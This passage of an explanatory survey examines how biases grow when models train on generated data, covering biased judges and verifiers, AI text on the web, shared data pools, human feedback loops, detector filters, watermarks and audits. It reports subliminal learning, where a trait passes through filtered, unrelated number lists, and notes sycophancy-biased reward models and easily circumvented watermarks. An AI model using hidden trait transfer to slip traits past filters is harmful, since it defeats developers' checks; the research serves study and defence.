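Amplification was also harder to detect under continued preference training, because coherence scores mostly stayed high as the traits grew, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. The researchers also measured how many plausible next words a model had at each step. At first this number rose with belief in luck, which suggests that the model was expressing the trait in new ways instead of repeating one phrase. It fell sharply in three runs with more extreme settings, the same three in which coherence broke down.

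These experiments used small data sets. A gap between groups could grow as these traits did if users gave higher ratings to unequal treatment, but the experiments did not test this.

### When a model does the choosing

Many self-improvement methods replace human raters with a model that scores or compares outputs, so this judge's preferences drive the chain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such judges on pairs of answers that differed in a single biased feature, such as flattery, and found that they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models, which supply the scores in preference training. They found that the scores were biased towards length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular models, and were also affected by the order of the answers. Correcting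 the reward models' internal workings reduced the simpler biases without making the scores less reliable, but other biases resisted the correction.

A verifier's errors can determine the final result of a chain. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analysed a linear regression that is repeatedly retrained on generated examples approved by a verifier. Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the estimate moves towards the value encoded in the verifier.

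| Verifier | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Estimate improves | Estimate reaches the true value |
| Slightly biased | Estimate can improve | Improvement stops or reverses |
| Strongly biased | Estimate gets worse | Estimate may collapse |

The case in the middle row is the most likely to mislead a developer, because a few successful rounds are weak evidence about later ones. Generating more examples doesn't remove the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier were biased toward a stereotype, a chain that started without that stereotype could acquire it.

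A model that judges its own outputs offers little independent correction. In Ren and colleagues' light experiment, the final rules explained fewer of the original examples when models checked their own rules than when an external program checked them. Language models also tend to favour their own outputs, and training a model on its own ratings amplifies this preference, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026).

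The same tendency could weaken the protection that real data provide. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* reports that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. A developer who used a language model to select the best documents from a mix of human and generated text would therefore discard the human text more often, and lose some of the independent data that could hold back the drift.

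## From single chains to the web: many models, people and filters

Most laboratory chains have one model, one task and little or no new human text. Web text collected in 2026 mixes the output of many models with text that people wrote, edited or chose to publish, and with pages older than any chatbot. Developers then filter this mixture and often add generated text on purpose. Some of these differences slow the growth of a bias, but others add new ways for it to spread.

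### How much of the web AI has written

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram v3, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from practically none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

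A web crawl also contains old pages, so its AI share is lower. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

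| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text | Adjusted for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in Common Crawl | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| | Those published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages in Common Crawl | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
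| | English only | August 2026 | 32.8% | Yes |
| | No English | August 2026 | 17.0% | Yes |

Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share p of human pages and catches a share s of AI pages, the true AI share is

(f − p) / (s − p)

For example, if a detector flags 25% of pages, and it flags 4.5% of human-written pages and 72% of model-written ones, the true share of model-written pages is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false alarms on crawls from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models.

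The 10% in the table comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), who used the same archive and one of the same detectors. It is hard to reconcile with 32.8%. Their detector flagged only about 1% of pages from 2021, so they probably ran it at a more cautious setting, but it would have to miss around 70% of AI text to explain the whole difference. Their figure for recent pages is also uncertain because, according to the Pew Research Center, where they work, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The corrected estimate is better, though for languages other than English it relies on a weak detector that caught only 36% of AI text in tests.

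AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, against 11.6% from the most-linked. A developer who favours well-linked sites therefore collects less AI text, but also less text from the small businesses, local organisations and personal sites that few other sites link to.

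These shares are far from the worst case tested in the laboratory. Under Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, the multiplier on a model's own error would be 1.33 if models wrote a quarter of each new batch, and 1.5 if they wrote a third. The theorem covers labels written by a faithful model, so it is only a rough guide to web text. At the current rate of growth, models would write half of the crawled web by about the end of 2029, which would raise the multiplier to 2.

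The effects on the web's content are visible but modest so far. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant evidence that factual errors or uniformity of style had increased with the AI share. The loss of variety matters most for small groups, but they did not examine whose subjects or views had become rarer.

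### Generated data that developers add on purpose

Developers also produce training text themselves. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page, for instance as a clearer article or as questions and answers, which yields more text from the same source. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B for all its rephrasing of web text. Applying five prompts to pages of medium-high quality produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

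Its much larger successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and generated web text together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion. Qwen models also generated some of the newer material, including step-by-step reasoning about moral scenarios, which creates a direct route for one company's model to influence another's judgments about people.

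Other open models are trained on similar data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them web text, made for a family of models, the largest of which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Developers also use each other's data sets. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), NVIDIA data labelled as synthetic makes up about 9% of the training tokens.

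The largest commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of generated data, along with specialised internal and third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions generated text and images, some from unreleased Anthropic models. Neither company states how much generated data it used.

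European law requires these summaries, and the official template calls for developers to identify the models that generated their data (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*). Compliance is patchy. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 summaries and judged 20 to be missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese developer, although Chinese models produce much of the generated data in open data sets. Anthropic's summary does not list the models that generated the data, according to the lab's assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

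Generated text is already a large part of training, and models have kept improving. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which small models were trained entirely on generated text based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than versions of the same model trained on Wikipedia or educational documents.

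Much of this text differs from the output in the laboratory chains because it starts from a human source. A faithful rewrite of a page about a female surgeon is still about a female surgeon, much as human captions determined whom Stable Diffusion drew in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The source has less influence over wording, and a rewrite of a page in African-American English may well come out in standard English. For the Wikipedia-based data, a single large model with rotating instructions produced a narrow range of questions, so the developers set the mix of question types, user profiles and languages themselves. Setting the mix does not add people who are missing from the chosen articles. None of these reports compares a fairness gap before and after adding the generated text.

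### When many models share a pool

A model that trains on other models' text inherits some of their errors and dilutes its own. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes this with a weight for each pair of models, equal to the share of one model's generated training data that comes from the other. The single chain is the special case in which all of each model's generated training data comes from itself.

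In the invented example below, human text has a 20-point gap between two groups, and people write half of each new batch. Each model reproduces the gap in its data and adds or subtracts 10 points.

| Where the other half of the data comes from | Long-run gap, model 1 | Long-run gap, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own output; model 1 adds 10, model 2 subtracts 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Both models equally; model 1 adds 10, model 2 subtracts 10 | 30 | 10 |
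| Both models equally; both add 10 | 40 | 40 |

When two models share a pool of data, opposite errors in the pool cancel, so each model is left only with the error it adds itself. Sharing does not reduce an error that both models make.

Real errors fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of M models has a typical error of size s, and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. The typical error of their average is then

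s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If ten models' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of their average error is 3.2 points when the errors are unrelated, but 7.4 when the correlation between them is 0.5. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the second figure below about 7.1.

Training on shared text also tends to make models more alike, which raises ρ. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on each other's output converged. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Hodel and West divided a fixed body of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models and retrained the models on their collective output. Collapse was faster with fewer models. However, these models differed only in the text they were trained on, and commercial models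 share much of their training data.

### How alike the models' biases are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations exaggerate the models' agreement because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

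*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alike models look in such comparisons depends on how much agreement the researcher expects to begin with. Even unrelated models agree more often than chance would predict, because models tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by looking only at questions that two models both get wrong. On one set of benchmark results, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

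Evidence about stereotypes is more relevant here. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models write stories in ten languages and looked for associations between social groups and other attributes. Every model produced harmful stereotypes, and the same ones recurred in models from different developers, though they varied with the language of the prompt. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, tested six models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Religion produced the largest imbalance for every model in every language, ahead of race and gender.

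This suggests that mixing today's models would leave much of their stereotyping in place. But the same data can shift a shared bias differently in different models. In the salary experiments by Li and colleagues, generated biographies moved the Qwen3 models in favour of men and GPT-4o-mini in favour of women. Mixing their output might cancel some of those changes, though nobody has tested this over repeated rounds with models of that kind.

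### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A bias can spread through generated data even after a developer removes every example that expresses it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering the lists, which contained nothing about owls that a filter could catch, they trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

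Their explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Giving the first model a trait moves its weights slightly in some direction. Training the copy to imitate any kind of output from the first model moves the copy's weights in the same direction, so the copy acquires the trait too. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. When the two models started from different base models, the trait generally didn't pass between them.

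It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that researchers have found it in several OpenAI models and in small models from Alibaba and Google, but attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the experiments on its models can't easily settle whether LoRA is the cause.

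The risk is probably small for web text, because most of it comes from models with different starting weights. GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect it to have hidden traits from the GPT-5 models that wrote some of its data. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model with the same starting weights, as in many laboratory chains. The original experiments tested animal preferences and general misalignment, so we don't yet know whether a gap between groups of people can pass from model to model this way.

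### People who learn from a biased model

Human text limits a bias only while the people who write it are independent of the models. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this independence in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the main experiment, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad on average. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, although the correct answers were evenly split. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants then did the task alongside the network, giving their own answer to each question before seeing the network's. The share of "sad" among these first answers rose to 56%, from 50% before they worked with the network.

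People also changed their minds in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs, compared with 11% when another person's did. Contact with the AI increased bias more than contact with people did, both because the network exaggerated the original tendency and because participants treated it differently. Participants often didn't notice the network's influence.

In another experiment, on a social stereotype, participants chose which of several people was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men, they chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32%.

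In the face task, people moved about 40% of the way from their own starting point to the network's. A small change to the theory of model-written labels shows what this could do to a loop. Let α be the share of new data that people write, δ the bias a model adds, and c how far people move from their original bias towards the model's. The total added bias then settles at

δ / (α(1 − c))

Suppose the gap in the original human data is 20 points, δ is 10 and half the data comes from people. The model's gap settles at 40 points if people are independent of the model, and at 53 if their own gap moves 40% of the way toward the model's. In the second case, the half of the data that comes from people limits the gap only as much as a 30% share from independent people would.

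The 40% figure comes from quick judgments of ambiguous pictures, made minutes after interacting with a biased system, so it is a poor estimate for someone writing a web page. People also have other influences, including each other. The experiments do show that if a developer removed every generated page, the remaining pages would still carry some of the models' influence through the people who use them.

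### Filters that remove people

Deleting text that a detector labels as AI-generated can help protect training data, but early detectors often mislabeled the work of people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, while they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Many detectors flag predictable wording as AI-generated, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When ChatGPT rewrote the foreign students' essays with richer vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

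Error rates vary widely among newer detectors. On pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model used by Visokay and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages combining English with another language. A developer who started with 1,000 human pages of each kind and deleted the flagged ones would keep 955 English-only pages but only 715 bilingual ones. The errors cluster within sites, so website templates may have triggered many of them, but the developer would still lose the pages. Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages, so a developer could avoid this kind of error by paying for a better detector.

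The benefit is also partial, because the open model catches only about 72% of AI text in English. Filtering with it would cut the AI share of English-only pages from 33% to about 12%. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI helps non-native speakers and people with limited literacy take part online. Deleting all AI-edited text, even with a perfect detector, would remove these people's contributions.

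Filters for other purposes have similar effects. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. C4's makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This filter removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, many of which were inoffensive.

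Quality filters are subtler because they learn from examples which text to keep. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high school newspapers. This kind of filter favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The scores did not track factual accuracy, so they reflected something closer to style.

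Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to ten filters in *AboutMe*, using 10.3 million pages on which website owners describe themselves. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and language filters missed English from some parts of the world. Filters can also overrate pages. NVIDIA found that its own gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as everyday conversations and advertisements.

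A fixed filter removes about the same share of a group's text each time, so on its own it causes a steady loss rather than a growing one. Filtering becomes part of a feedback loop when a developer trains the next filter on text that earlier filters selected, or uses the latest language model to score quality. The new filter or model may then give lower scores to a dialect that has become rare in the training data.

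### Watermarks and records of origin

A watermark marks generated text when a model writes it, so that nobody has to guess later from its style. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into two lists before each new token, and the model slightly favours one of them. Someone who knows the rule can count how often the text uses the favoured list. If the lists are equally long and g of T tokens come from the favoured one, the evidence is

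z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

An ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100 from the favoured list. A count of 140 gives a z-score of 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million such texts.

This has an unintended advantage for fairness. The lists are effectively random, so a writer with a small vocabulary is about as unlikely as anyone else to use unusually many words from the favoured list, unless the text repeats the same phrases many times. The false alarms that Liang and colleagues found should largely disappear.

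Watermarks identify only text from developers who use them, and anyone running an open model can leave them out. Paraphrasing also weakens them. Dolezal and colleagues consider watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws relying on them will be adequate. Developers can use watermarks to exclude some generated text, but the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the page.

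Another approach is to keep records of origin. Under standards such as C2PA, software attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file, showing where it came from and how it has changed. Dolezal and colleagues favour using such records to verify that a person was involved. This would give developers a supply of text known to be human, but a signature cannot show whether the author copied from a chatbot or picked up its views. If developers kept only signed text, the signature requirement could also become another filter, excluding people who lack the right software or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

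The simplest record of a text's origin is its date. Text archived before late 2022 was almost all written by people, but it lacks newer words, newer communities and later corrections to what people believed at the time.

### Bias across released models

If the loops mattered in practice, we might expect stereotypes to grow from one released model to the next, but the available audits can't show whether this happens. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested 24 models in 30 languages and found that larger models expressed stronger gender stereotypes, both before and after training to follow instructions. That finding compares model sizes rather than successive releases. Larger models may simply learn the patterns in human text more thoroughly, which would produce the same result even if none of them had been trained on generated text.

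Developers also train models after the main phase to discourage offensive answers, and they change the method with almost every release, which makes releases even harder to compare. Suppose a stereotype gap in the underlying model grows from 10 to 14 points between two versions, but the later training removes half of the gap in the first version and three quarters in the second. The released models would show gaps of 5 and 3.5 points, so an auditor who tested only those models would conclude that the gap had shrunk.

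Such training can also reduce one kind of bias and miss another. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models the same content in African-American English and in standard American English and asked them about the speaker. The models assigned speakers of African-American English to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of a crime. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but did not reduce this prejudice. Larger models showed less open bias but more bias about dialect.

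The same problem affects comparisons between companies. In every test, Sun found less bias in the three commercial models than in the three open ones, but the difference could come from cleaner data, more alignment training or filters around the commercial services.

To detect a loop, researchers would have to test the base versions of successive models, before alignment training, on the same questions. They would also have to know how much model-generated text each was trained on. Outsiders could attempt this with the Nemotron series, because NVIDIA releases its base models and much of its training data. For GPT-6 Astra, outsiders know which earlier models contributed text, but they don't have the base model or know how much text those models contributed.
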